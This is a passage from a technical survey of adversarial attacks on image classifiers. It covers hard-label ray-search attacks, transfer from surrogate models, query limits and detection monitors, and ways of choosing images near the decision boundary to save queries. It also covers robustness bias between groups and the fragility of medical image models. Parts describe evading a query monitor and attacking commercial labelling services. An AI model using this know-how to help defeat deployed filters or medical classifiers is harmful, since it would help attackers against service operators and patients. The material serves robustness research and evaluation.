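Another group of attacks searches for the direction in which a ray from the original image reaches the boundary soonest. Sign-OPT turns the ray slightly and queries the model once, at the distance where the old ray met the boundary. If the label there is wrong, the new ray reaches the boundary sooner. Xu and colleagues added momentum to this search in ARS-OPT, which estimates the next turn from a point slightly ahead of the current ray. A second version, PARS-OPT, also uses gradients from surrogate models. The table shows their mean L2 distances for untargeted attacks on two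 ImageNet networks, the convolutional Inception-v4 and the more recent Swin Transformer.

| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | 45.9 | 10.6 |
| CGBA-H | 15.1 | 4.1 | 29.2 | 7.8 |
| QEBA | 16.5 | 3.7 | 31.1 | 7.0 |
| ARS-OPT in a smaller space | 25.0 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 4.0 |
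| PARS-OPT with two surrogates | 9.9 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.2 |

These figures are means, which a few difficult images can raise a lot, so they can't be compared with the medians in the HopSkipJump table. The means show a large improvement over HopSkipJump, but the gain over later attacks depends on the target model. Without surrogates, the new method clearly beats CGBA-H and QEBA on the Swin Transformer. On Inception-v4, it is behind both at 2,000 queries and slightly behind QEBA at 10,000.

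Attackers need far fewer queries under a loose L-infinity budget. RayS considers only rays along which every pixel value rises or falls by the same amount. It starts with all values rising, reverses large blocks and then smaller ones, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer. ADBA speeds this up by comparing two candidate rays without measuring both distances exactly.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improve the start of the search with DPAttack, described in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. DPAttack derives its first ray from the frequencies in the image itself, which takes no queries, and then reverses whole patches of that pattern. They tested it on 200 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, changing each pixel by at most 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. DPAttack succeeded on 55% of the images after 50 queries and 97.5% after 1,000, compared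 with 22.5% and 93.5% for ADBA, so the improvement is mainly in the first few hundred queries. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, DPAttack succeeded on only 48.5% of images within 1,000 queries, and ADBA on 45%.

The comparison with HopSkipJump in the same tests is less reliable. Liu and colleagues report that it succeeded on 21% of images after 5,000 queries. Chen and colleagues had earlier reported a median L-infinity distance of 0.017 for the same kind of network and number of queries, so at least half of their images were well within a budget of 0.05. Liu and colleagues probably ran HopSkipJump with poor settings or optimised it for a different norm.

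DPAttack also changed the top label for 75% to 100% of images on four commercial image-labelling services, with a median of just over 20 queries and the same budget of 0.05. Any change of label counted as a success, which is a much easier goal than producing a chosen label.

To move an image into a chosen class, the attacker first has to find a ray that reaches that class's region. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, tested rays based on whether each value rises or falls between the original image and another image. Because the size of each change is ignored, the ray doesn't usually pass through the other image. On ImageNet, 10.1% of rays based on an image of the chosen class reached that class, compared with 0.5% of rays based on an unrelated image. Their attack makes varied copies of images from the chosen class, tests each resulting ray with one query, and passes one that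 reaches the class to the RayS search. They report a higher success rate than five other attacks at every query limit they tested, from 500 to 5,000.

### Why the measured distance can change from run to run

All these searches can end at different parts of the boundary depending on where they start. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on the same image, each run ended at one of two places, both at similar distances from the image. HopSkipJump's distances often vary much more between runs.

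Xu (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, ran untargeted HopSkipJump ten times on each of 200 correctly classified images. An image's distance to the boundary counted as stable if its standard deviation across the runs was less than a tenth of its mean. The distance was unstable for 64 of the CIFAR-10 images and 118 of the images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

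The distance varied between runs mainly because the attack ended in different wrong classes. It was stable for 92 of the 93 CIFAR-10 images whose runs all ended in the same wrong class, but unstable for 63 of the 107 whose runs ended in different ones. The random starting image falls in some class's region, and the search may then follow that region's edge even if another class is closer to the original image.

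Xu therefore ran the targeted version once for every wrong class, starting each time from a real image of that class, and kept the shortest distance. The table shows how often each method came within 10% of the shortest distance any of the three methods found.

| Version of HopSkipJump | Images within 10% of the shortest distance, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Untargeted | 107 |
| Every wrong class | 200 |
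| Every wrong class at first, then only the most promising | 199 |

Trying every class takes about nine times as many queries with ten classes and 99 times as many with 100. The third version uses fewer queries by progressively dropping the classes with the longest distances. A single untargeted run is a poor way to measure boundary distance, since it gave a noticeably longer distance than necessary for nearly half of the images. This matters for Xu's subject, a privacy attack that uses boundary distance to guess whether an image was in the training set.

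### Transfer from a surrogate model

A perturbation transfers if the attacker computed it on a surrogate model and it also fools the target. The surrogate may be a model trained on similar images, or one that the attacker trains on images labelled by the target. Training on the target's labels needs many queries and has had little success with complex models, according to Suya and colleagues.

Transfer is much less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. In ImageNet tests by Suya and colleagues, perturbations computed on a single surrogate produced the chosen class on the target at most 0.2% of the time. Using several surrogates together raised this to 3.4%. Attacks that used queries to estimate the target's gradient succeeded nearly every time.

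The usual explanation for transfer is that models trained on similar data have similar boundaries. Suya and colleagues cite Liu and co-authors, who observed this but also found that the gradients of ImageNet models were almost at right angles to one another. Suya's group compared gradients on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the images produced during white-box attacks, and also found that the cosine between them was close to zero.

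These findings can both be true because the boundaries of two models can be close together overall and still differ in their fine detail. The gradient of the margin at a boundary point is at right angles to the boundary, so if two boundaries coincided exactly, the two gradients there would line up. But a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a point and, as Suya and colleagues suggest, may change greatly with small changes to the image.

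Weak agreement between two models' gradients can save an attacker many queries, even when the gradients are almost at right angles and most perturbations don't transfer directly. A cosine of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of 87 degrees, but in 150,528 dimensions it is 19 times the typical cosine of a random direction. By the formula above, a label-only attacker would need about 590 queries to get an estimate that good.

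Suya and colleagues combined surrogate models with queries by starting score-based attacks from surrogate-made perturbations that had failed to transfer to the target. This reduced the average number of queries by over 75% on ordinarily trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which suggests that the failed perturbations had already moved the images closer to the target's boundary. However, they found no evidence that surrogate gradients could help direct the search.

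Xu and colleagues used surrogate gradients differently and did benefit from them. Their attack follows the current ray to the surrogate's boundary and takes the gradient there. It then queries the target to measure how much turning the ray in that direction would shorten it, and weights the gradient accordingly. An unhelpful gradient therefore does little harm beyond using up the queries needed to test it.

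A surrogate model helps more when it is similar to the target model. On the Swin Transformer, the mean distance after 2,000 queries was 41.9 without a surrogate and 29.3 with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Adding ConViT, whose design is closer to the target's, reduced it to 12.7. The advantage shrinks as the attack makes more queries. For targeted attacks on Inception-v4 with 20,000 queries, a version without surrogates gave the best result.

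### Query limits and monitoring

A service can make attacks harder by returning only a label, limiting the number of queries, or looking for suspicious ones. Limiting only the rate gives little protection. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, an attacker could make 25,000 queries in 14 minutes, and the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million in about 11 hours. Charging for each query or capping the total protects better, but it is less effective against recent attacks, which sometimes need only a few dozen queries, or against an attacker who can choose the easiest images.

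The number of queries may also be a poor measure of how hard an attack is to carry out. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that attacks usually treat all queries alike, although some can cause the attacker more trouble than others. For instance, a service that blocks banned pictures might suspend an account after a few blocked uploads but ignore any number of accepted ones. An attacker would then prefer a search that uses more queries but has fewer images blocked.

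Query-based attacks also submit long sequences of nearly identical images, which a service can monitor for. Liu and colleagues found that one such monitor detected nearly every run of the existing attacks they tested, but no runs of a version of DPAttack that they had adapted to avoid it. Monitoring can therefore stop standard attacks, but a service can't rely on it against an attacker who knows how it works. It is even less useful against transfer attacks, because the attacker may submit only one image.

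## Why would an attacker choose images that already lie near the boundary?

Some attackers need only one or a few misclassified images and can choose from a large collection. No attack can flip an image whose distance to the boundary exceeds the attack's budget, so queries on such images are wasted. Images near the boundary also tend to take fewer queries, because the attack has less distance to cover. An attacker who chooses well can therefore succeed every time, even if the same attack would fail on most images.

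### Ten images and one budget

Suppose a classifier classifies ten images correctly, and their L-infinity distances to the decision boundary are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.3, 2.1, 3.0, 4.8, 6.5 and 9.0 grey levels (units of 1/255). The table shows how often an ideal attack would succeed.

| Budget | All ten images | Nearest four | Farthest six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 50% | 100% | 17% |
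| 4/255 | 70% | 100% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 90% | 100% | 83% |

At a budget of one grey level, the same attack on the same classifier succeeds on 40% of all ten images and 100% of the four nearest the boundary. A success rate therefore means little unless the attacker or evaluator states how they selected the images. They should also leave out images that the classifier already gets wrong, since these need no attack.

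The size of the pool matters too. Even if a classifier has 99% robust accuracy, with 1% of images within the attacker's budget, a random pool of 300 images will contain at least one of them 95% of the time. Robust accuracy is an average over images, so it doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who needs only the weakest image in the pool.

Choosing images near the boundary also saves queries on images the attacker can't flip. Suppose that a success takes 500 queries and that the attacker gives up on an image after 5,000. An attacker with a perturbation budget of 1/255 who takes the ten images in random order will try an average of 4.8 unreachable images before flipping all four reachable ones, using about 26,000 queries in total. Starting with the nearest images flips the same four in 2,000 queries.

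The images nearest the boundary may need a change of only 0.2 or 0.4 grey levels, but rounding to whole levels removes a change that small. An attacker who has to save the image as an 8-bit file should therefore use the full level, which works as long as the boundary doesn't curve back within that distance.

### How much do distances vary?

An attacker would gain little by selecting images if they were all about equally far from the boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, measured these distances for a network that told ships from planes in CIFAR-10. For each image, they searched for the nearest "flip point", where the two classes have equal probability. Finding the exact distance is intractable in general, as *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes, so Yousefzadeh and O'Leary made the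 problem smaller by giving their network 200 numbers summarising the patterns in each image instead of its pixels. The network classified 84% of test images correctly. They ran several optimisation programs on each image, and the programs almost always ended at the same point.

The images' L2 distances from their flip points varied widely. One was 0.178 and another was 2.14, twelve times as large. A fixed-budget attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 moved the first image 0.494, nearly three times as far as necessary. No attack with that budget could have flipped the second image. Many training images were also more than 0.5 from the boundary, while others were much closer.

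We can infer little about larger networks from the actual distances, but distances often vary widely from image to image. Robustness-perturbation curves also show this variation. The curves of defended networks fall gradually, whereas they would drop to zero all at once if every image were equally far from the boundary.

### Choosing images to save queries

Suya and colleagues, who combined surrogate models with queries, also tested image selection. In what they call a batch attack, the attacker has a pool of images that the target classifies correctly and wants to turn as many as possible into adversarial examples with few queries. The target returns scores. Their strategy has two phases:

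1. **Try transfer first.** Run PGD on the surrogates for every image, which takes no queries. Put the images that fool the most surrogates at the front and, among those that fool equally many, start with the ones that took the fewest PGD steps. Submit each altered image to the target once, in this order. Any that fool it have cost one query each.
2. **Attack the rest in order of promise.** The single query has already returned scores for each altered image that failed. Use them to calculate how far the wanted class is behind the leading class, in log-probability, and start with the image that has the smallest gap. Run a query-based attack from the altered image, but measure the budget from the original.

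When any wrong class will do, the gap in phase 2 is the true class's lead over its closest rival.

The group tested the strategy on 100 ImageNet images with a budget of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. They chose a hard goal, the class that the target classifier rated least likely for each image. The table gives the average number of queries over five runs. "Perfect order" is what an attacker could achieve by knowing in advance how many queries each image needs.

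| Adversarial examples wanted | Random order | Two-phase strategy | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,046 | 28 | 1 |
| 2 | 45,136 | 39 | 2 |
| 5 | 135,406 | 18,351 | 3,992 |
| 10 | 285,855 | 78,844 | 34,949 |

For ten adversarial examples, the strategy saved 72% of the queries. The jump between two examples and five comes from the low transfer rate. Only about three of the 100 altered images fooled the target straight away, and after that the attacker had to run full query-based attacks.

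The ranking accounts for only part of the saving. The attacker in the random-order column finishes attacking one image before trying the next, and so misses the benefit of trying every transfer first. Images that didn't transfer took an average of about 31,000 queries per success, so an attacker who tried all the transfers and then took the rest at random would need about 218,000 queries to get from three examples to ten. The ranking reduces that number by a little under two thirds.

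Trying transferred images first helped even more against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, where any wrong class counted as a success. Finding ten adversarial examples in a pool of 1,000 images took 24,054 queries in random order and 20 with the two-phase strategy. But about a hundred of the altered images transferred directly, so submitting each altered image once in random order would have found ten after about 101 queries, and ranking the images reduced that to 20.

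In the second phase, after the transfers on CIFAR-10, the group needed 26,336 queries to find ten more adversarial examples when they attacked images in random order, 3,465 when they ranked images by PGD steps on the surrogates, and 1,248 when they ranked them by the target's scores. One query to the target was therefore a better guide than information from the surrogates, which required no target queries.

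An attacker without surrogates can still rank the original images by the target's scores. This worked well on the CIFAR-10 network, where it reduced the number of queries needed for ten adversarial examples from 25,005 to 1,070. Most of those 1,070 queries were probably used to score each of the 1,000 images once. The ranking was less reliable on ImageNet. The first success took 32,490 queries, compared with 22,178 when images were attacked in random order, though ten successes took 39% fewer queries than in random order. Suya and colleagues suspect that ImageNet networks overfit natural images, which would make the scores of unaltered images less informative.

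These experiments show that some images take far fewer queries to attack than others, and that an attacker can partly predict which ones. The images that take fewer queries are probably closer to the boundary on average, but the experiments can't confirm this because they didn't measure distance to the boundary.

### Why confidence is an unreliable guide

The logit margin, a gap between scores, isn't a distance to the boundary, as *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out, though it is tempting to use as one because it is easy to obtain. An image with a large margin can still be near the boundary if the margin falls steeply as the image changes. The table shows this for two images and a two-class classifier with a nearly flat boundary.

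| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 6 | 2 |
| Confidence in the true class | 99.8% | 88.1% |
| Fall in margin per grey level | 5 | 0.5 |
| Boundary distance | 1.2 levels | 4 levels |

An attacker who started with the least confident prediction would choose B, although A is more than three times closer to the boundary.

With many classes, confidence can be a poor guide to the margin. Suppose a network gives one image a probability of 60% for the true class and 40% for a single rival. The margin is ln(60/40), or about 0.4. For a second image, the network gives the true class a lower probability, 50%, and spreads the other half evenly over 99 classes. That margin is about 4.6, more than ten times as large.

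The margin guarantees a minimum distance to the boundary if the logits can change only so fast. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) uses such limits, known as Lipschitz constants, to connect margins with robustness. If the true class's logit can change by at most L₁ per unit of L-infinity distance and the rival's by at most L₂, an image must move at least m/(L₁ + L₂) to close a margin of m. But the limits have to hold even where the logits change fastest, so the guaranteed distance may be far below the true one. Ranking images by margin gives the right order of distance from the boundary only if the logits change at similar rates for all of them.

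In some networks, the logit margin seems to be a good proxy for an image's distance to the decision boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls this property "margin consistency" and reports that, in robustly trained networks with high margin consistency, the logit margin was good at identifying the images that attacks could flip. The paper adds that distances may be uninformative for networks with no robust accuracy, because every image is then vulnerable within the perturbation budget. An attacker could still benefit from ranking those images if they wanted an especially small perturbation or had very few queries.

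A white-box attacker can estimate an image's distance from the boundary by dividing the margin by the size of the gradient, but the estimate is rough when the boundary curves. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that it was too small by a factor of about two for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some that were farther away, so an image at a true distance of 0.2 could appear to be at 0.01. Moving along the gradient until the label changed was much more accurate, giving distances on average only 6% longer than the shortest one. For 7% of images, however, this search left the range of valid pixel values before reaching the boundary. An attacker can therefore sort a large pool of images by distance quite accurately with one gradient and a short line search per image.

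### Predicting nearness on an unseen network

An attacker without access to the target's gradients has to use other models to predict which images lie near the target's decision boundary. Raina and Gales (2023) trained a detector to do this in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*. They called an image "attackable" if the fast gradient sign method could change its predicted class with an L-infinity perturbation smaller than 0.05, and "robust" if it needed more than 0.39. For pixel values from 0 to 1, these thresholds are about 13 and 99 grey levels, so even some "attackable" images need a fairly large change.

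For each of three networks with different designs (VGG, ResNeXt and DenseNet), Raina and Gales trained a small classifier to predict whether an image was attackable from the network's internal summary of it. Their detector averaged the three predictions. They tested it on new images with a fourth network, a Wide ResNet, which had not been used to train the detector. They built a second detector for robust images in the same way.

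The table compares the detectors with two simpler methods, which rank images by the target's confidence or by the average confidence of the three known networks. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines precision (the share of selected images that are correct choices) with recall (the share of all correct choices that the method selects).

| Images to find | Target's confidence | Known networks' confidence | Detector |
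|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable on the target, CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| Attackable on the target, CIFAR-100 | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
| Attackable on all four networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
| Attackable on all four networks, CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Robust on the target, CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.435 |
| Robust on the target, CIFAR-100 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.385 |
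| Robust on all four networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| Robust on all four networks, CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |

Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is an inadequate proxy for an image's distance from the boundary. Their results for robust images mostly support this, but an attacker wants attackable images, and their detector was little better than uncertainty at finding those. On CIFAR-10, the target model's own confidence was slightly better than the detector at finding images that were attackable on that model.

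The slope of the margin may explain why confidence can identify many images near the boundary and still be poor at finding distant ones. An image with a small margin is close to the boundary unless the slope there is unusually shallow, so low confidence is a fairly good sign of nearness. An image with a large margin may be far away, or it may be close because the slope is steep.

High F1 scores for identifying attackable images should also be read with some caution. If 75% of the images in a set were attackable, a method that selected every image would score 0.86 without any skill. Raina and Gales also chose the cut-off that gave each method its best F1 score, which an attacker couldn't do without already knowing which images were attackable.

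The fast gradient sign method is a crude way to measure distance. Raina and Gales repeated the test with eight-step PGD, which found smaller perturbations, so they lowered the thresholds to 0.03 and 0.10. The detector still led the better confidence measure by only about 0.02 for images that were attackable on the target. The two attacks ranked images in much the same order, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.95, so a weak attack can be useful for choosing images even if its distances are misleading.

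When ranking images for transfer, Suya and colleagues similarly found that the gap between a surrogate's top two probabilities worked about as well as the number of PGD steps. A simple measure is probably good enough for an attacker who only wants to avoid the hardest images.

### Does distance settle how vulnerable an image is?

Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022) argue in *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability* that boundary distance alone is not enough to measure an image's vulnerability. They attacked CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18 with PGD and DeepFool, and plotted each image's distance against the number of steps the attack took to change its label. Images at similar distances often needed very different numbers of steps, and the overall correlation was low. They consider an image less vulnerable if the attack needs more steps, so they conclude that images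 at the same distance can differ in vulnerability.

Under the usual definition, which *MMA Training* (2018) also uses, an image's distance to the boundary is the smallest budget that can flip it. If two images have exactly the same distance in the attack's own norm, the same budget is therefore enough to flip both.

Nayak and colleagues estimated an image's distance to the boundary by the L2 length of the perturbation that PGD or DeepFool found, which is only an upper bound on the true distance. PGD is a particularly poor choice for this because it is a fixed-budget attack, and *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) contrasts it with the unbounded attacks that suit such measurements. An L2 length also doesn't determine whether an L-infinity attack will succeed, since images at the same L2 distance from the boundary can be at different L-infinity distances.

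The number of steps depends on the attack as much as on the image. In the earlier one-pixel example, the step size alone decided whether the attack crossed the boundary quickly or never. Nayak and colleagues attribute their result to the winding paths that attacks take, and say distance would be a good estimate if the paths were straight. A winding path makes the boundary harder to find but does not change its distance from the image.

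Their objection does hold for an attacker with limited time or queries, because two images at the same distance from the boundary can take very different amounts of searching. If the perturbation must be very small, the attacker should rank images by distance, but if queries are limited, by the expected number of queries, as Suya and colleagues did.

### Are near images simply the ambiguous ones?

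The images nearest to the boundary might be those that people also find difficult, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. It would be understandable for a classifier to change its answer after a tiny change to such an image. Researchers can't check whether this explanation holds for photographs, because they don't know where the correct answer changes.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this problem by generating their own images. Each image shows a curve, and the classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program can calculate the right answer exactly. It can also change the numbers that generate the curve until a crossing appears or disappears, which gives an upper bound on the image's distance from the true boundary, where the right answer changes. This boundary may differ from the network's own, where its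 prediction changes.

Researchers trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million of these images, and it classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. Most of its ordinary mistakes were excusable because the images were close to the true boundary and a person would often struggle to see the changes that crossed it. About 53% of the misclassified images were within the smallest tested distance of that boundary, compared with 6% of all images.

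An adversarial pixel attack with an L2 budget of 0.15 made changes that were very hard to see, but it reduced accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. The images it caused the network to misclassify were no closer to the true boundary than images in general, and many of them had obvious crossings. The network's boundary was therefore close to almost every image, including easy ones.

Kindermans and Staats then trained a network with random noise added to the images. Under the same attack, it kept 92.84% accuracy, and most of the images it still misclassified were close to the true boundary. The images near this network's own boundary were mostly ambiguous.

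An attacker who faces an ordinary network can choose images that are near its boundary but clear to any person. Against a more robust network, the easiest images to flip may be ones that people would disagree about, which would make the attack less impressive and sometimes less useful. Someone evaluating such a network should check whether the successful attacks are on ambiguous images before treating them all as equally serious.

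The noise-trained network had huge amounts of training data and perfect labels, neither of which developers have for photographs. The researchers acknowledge that noise training has helped much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even on the curves, it worked less well when they doubled the width and height of the images. Accuracy was then 88.52% with an L2 budget of 0.30, which allows the same typical change per pixel as on the smaller images.

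### Classes and groups nearer to the boundary

Distance to the boundary can also differ systematically between kinds of image. Nayak and colleagues compared the most and least vulnerable classes of CIFAR-10 on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. These are cats and cars, respectively, in the data set's usual numbering.

| | Cars | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 92.5% | 48.3% |
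| Accuracy under PGD | 64.8% | 16.4% |
| Share of initially correct images that survived the attack | about 70% | about 34% |

The last row, calculated from the other two, shows that the network's difficulty with unaltered cats explains only part of the gap. Nayak and colleagues link the rest to fine detail. They removed the finest patterns from each image, one band at a time, until the prediction changed. On average, the network needed about nine bands to keep its prediction for a cat, but only one for a car. Many attacks change mainly fine detail, so images that depend on it may be easier to flip.

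When the groups consist of people, this becomes a question of fairness. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) use the term "robustness bias" for cases where one group in a data set is significantly closer to or farther from the boundary than the rest. They give an example from UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. Two groups can have the same ordinary accuracy and still differ in this way, so a standard accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem.

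Comparing two groups' whole curves is more informative than comparing their average distances, because an average doesn't show how many images an attacker can flip at a particular budget. Suppose the ten images in the first example belong to two groups, with distances of 0.2, 0.5, 1.3, 3.0 and 6.5 levels in the first and 0.4, 0.9, 2.1, 4.8 and 9.0 in the second. The first group is closer on average, at 2.3 levels compared with 3.4, but at a budget of one level, an attacker can flip two images from each group. At two levels, they can flip three from the first and still only two from the second.

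The measurements are also estimates. In *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, a thesis proposal that covers this research, Dooley (2022) uses attacks to get upper bounds on distance and a method based on random noise to get lower bounds. An apparent gap between groups could arise because an attack searches less effectively on one of them, so agreement between the two kinds of bound is stronger evidence than either alone. Dooley says that some groups, such as Black people, may be more susceptible to attack across many models. An attacker who wanted any successful example could exploit this by picking images from the more susceptible group, even with no interest in the people shown.

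Adversarial training doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Nayak and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the differences persisted afterwards and sometimes grew.

### Near images in labelling and testing

Developers also look for images near the boundary. In active learning, a developer has many unlabelled images and can have only some of them labelled. An image near the boundary is a good candidate because the model learns from its label which side it should be on. Raina and Gales describe methods, including one by Ducoffe and Precioso (2018), that attack the unlabelled images and select those that need the smallest perturbations. Some defences also give images near the boundary more weight in training.

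A software tester with too many images to check by hand could also start with those near the boundary, since a classifier is more likely to be wrong about them. Nayak and colleagues tested a version of this idea by sorting images into a group to trust and a group to send to a person. When they sorted by distance, the adversarially trained network had misclassified 24% to 33% of the images sent to a person, depending on the attack they used to measure distance. Combining distance with the fine-detail measure raised this to 35–36%. They only tested ordinary mistakes, so the result can't show that the combined measure is better at predicting which images an attacker can flip.

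Images near the boundary can be a poor choice when they are the only training data. The same group trained a small network to copy a larger one using 150 CIFAR-10 images per class. The small network reached an accuracy of 22.9% with the images nearest to the larger network's boundary, 46.1% with random images and 50.4% with the images that the combined measure rated most trustworthy.

### When the attacker can't choose the image

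Many attackers need the classifier to get one particular image wrong. Someone who wants a camera to misread the stop sign at one junction can't use a different sign, someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter has to upload that picture, and someone targeting one patient's scan can't substitute another. Their success then depends on that image's distance from the boundary. If it were the last of the ten images in the example, at 9.0 levels, no attack with a budget of 8/255 would work, even though that budget is enough for the other nine.

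Such an attacker may still have some choice. Each new photograph of the same sign, from a slightly different angle or in different light, has its own distance from the boundary, so the attacker can take many and select the closest. This doesn't help if the attacker has to alter an existing file.

If any wrong answer will do, the attacker can also choose which wrong class to aim for. Recent work on saving queries has focused more on this and other parts of the search than on the choice of image. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, found that attacks that only try to lower the true class's score waste queries by drifting between wrong classes. Their method lets the attack run briefly, then aims at whichever wrong class scores highest at that point. They tested it on five ImageNet networks with three attacks that use the target's scores. For attacks that search at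 random, it raised the success rate by up to 27 percentage points, and on a ResNet-50 it cut the average number of iterations by 43%. It didn't help attacks that estimate the gradient or that already use the logit margin as their loss, since the margin always compares the true class with the highest-scoring wrong class.

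## Do medical image classifiers fail under smaller changes?

Several studies have found that undefended medical classifiers fail under changes of one grey level or less. It is much less certain that they are more fragile than classifiers of everyday photographs, because few researchers have attacked both kinds in the same way.

### Attacks on retina, chest and skin images

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) trained three two-class classifiers in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*. The first detected moderate or worse diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. The second separated chest X-rays showing a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) from X-rays with no finding, and the third separated malignant from benign skin lesions. All three were ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, with new final layers for the medical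 task and input images of 224 × 224 pixels.

The group ran four white-box attacks and counted any wrong class as a success. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, Kurakin's repeated version of it with 40 steps, PGD with 20 steps, and PGD with the logit margin as its loss. The table shows accuracy in per cent at an L-infinity budget of 1/255.

| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
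| None | 91.0 | 94.0 | 87.6 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 1.2 | 1.9 | 30.0 |
| Repeated version, 40 steps | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| PGD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| PGD with logit-margin loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The skin test set had only 533 images. The published percentages match whole numbers of images only if they refer to the 467 that the network had originally classified correctly. In that case, the network still classified two of those correctly after the twenty-step PGD attack and 30% after the one-step attack. If the network had been linear around these images, one step would have worked as well as twenty, so its scores must curve noticeably even within this tiny perturbation limit.

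Ma and colleagues also trained chest X-ray networks with a third class (mass) and a fourth (nodule), and attacked them with a budget of only 0.3/255.

| Attack at 0.3/255 | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99 | 90.01 | 84.26 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 16.26 | 10.07 | 3.01 |
| Repeated version, 40 steps | 1.60 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| PGD | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
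| PGD with logit-margin loss | 0.49 | 1.84 | 0.17 |

They conclude that medical models with more classes are even easier to attack. This is plausible because an attacker who accepts any wrong class has more boundaries to choose from. The one-step attack gives the clearest support, but three of the attacks leave almost nothing to compare, and one of those doesn't follow the trend.

Extra classes seem to hinder, rather than help, an attacker who has no access to the model. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023), which includes its own experiments, reports that attacks prepared without querying the target were much harder against classifiers with many classes than against those with two. The survey suggests that boundaries between many classes are more complex and differ more between network designs, so a perturbation made on one network is less likely to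 work on another.

### A weak chest model and an uncertain unit

The successful attack on the two-class chest X-ray model is weak evidence about networks that can recognise a pneumothorax, because this model had barely learned to do so. Ma and colleagues also report the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 50%, and the chest model scored 61% before any attack. The retina and skin models scored 82% and 79%. A model can have an AUC of 61% and an accuracy of 94% only if more than four fifths of its test images belong to one class. A program that always answered "no finding" could also have a high accuracy on such a set.

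The size of the changes is also uncertain by a factor of two. Ma and colleagues scaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so one grey level in their inputs is 2/255, but they don't say which scale ε refers to. If it refers to the scaled inputs, a budget of 1/255 is half a grey level and 0.3/255 is 0.15 levels. If it refers to the usual range from 0 to 1, the budgets are 1 and 0.3 levels. The first reading would make the medical models look even more fragile, so the ambiguity doesn't weaken the claim, but it makes precise ratios to other studies unreliable.

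### Where the figure for natural images comes from

Ma and colleagues measured how hard an attack is by the budget it needs to succeed on nearly every image, for instance more than 99%. Attacks on the medical networks needed less than 1/255. They say targeted attacks on natural images often need more than 8/255, citing a graph in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They didn't attack a natural-image network themselves to get this figure, and their experiment had little in common with the one behind the graph.

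| | Medical experiment | Natural-image experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
| Number of classes | 2 to 4 | 1,000 |
| Aim of the attack | any wrong class | the class the network rates least likely |
| Smallest budget | 0.2/255 | 2/255 |
| Steps in the iterated attacks | 20 or 40 at every budget | two or three at the smallest budget, ten at 8/255 |

The attacker's aim makes the biggest difference. In a two-class problem, the only wrong class is also the least likely one, so a targeted attack is no harder than an untargeted one. With 1,000 classes, an attack aimed at the least likely class may have to make the classifier label a dog as an aeroplane. Kurakin and his co-authors targeted the least likely class because they found ordinary ImageNet errors, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog, uninteresting.

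In their untargeted attack, by contrast, a single gradient step of two grey levels halved the network's accuracy. They tested nothing smaller, so the graph doesn't show how many photographs would still be classified correctly after a change of one level.

In other experiments, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' attacks on large food photographs and HopSkipJump's attacks on ImageNet succeeded with typical pixel changes of about half a grey level or less. These figures describe the typical change, not the largest, so they don't translate directly into an L-infinity budget. But they make it very unlikely that undefended networks for photographs generally need changes of eight grey levels to fail.

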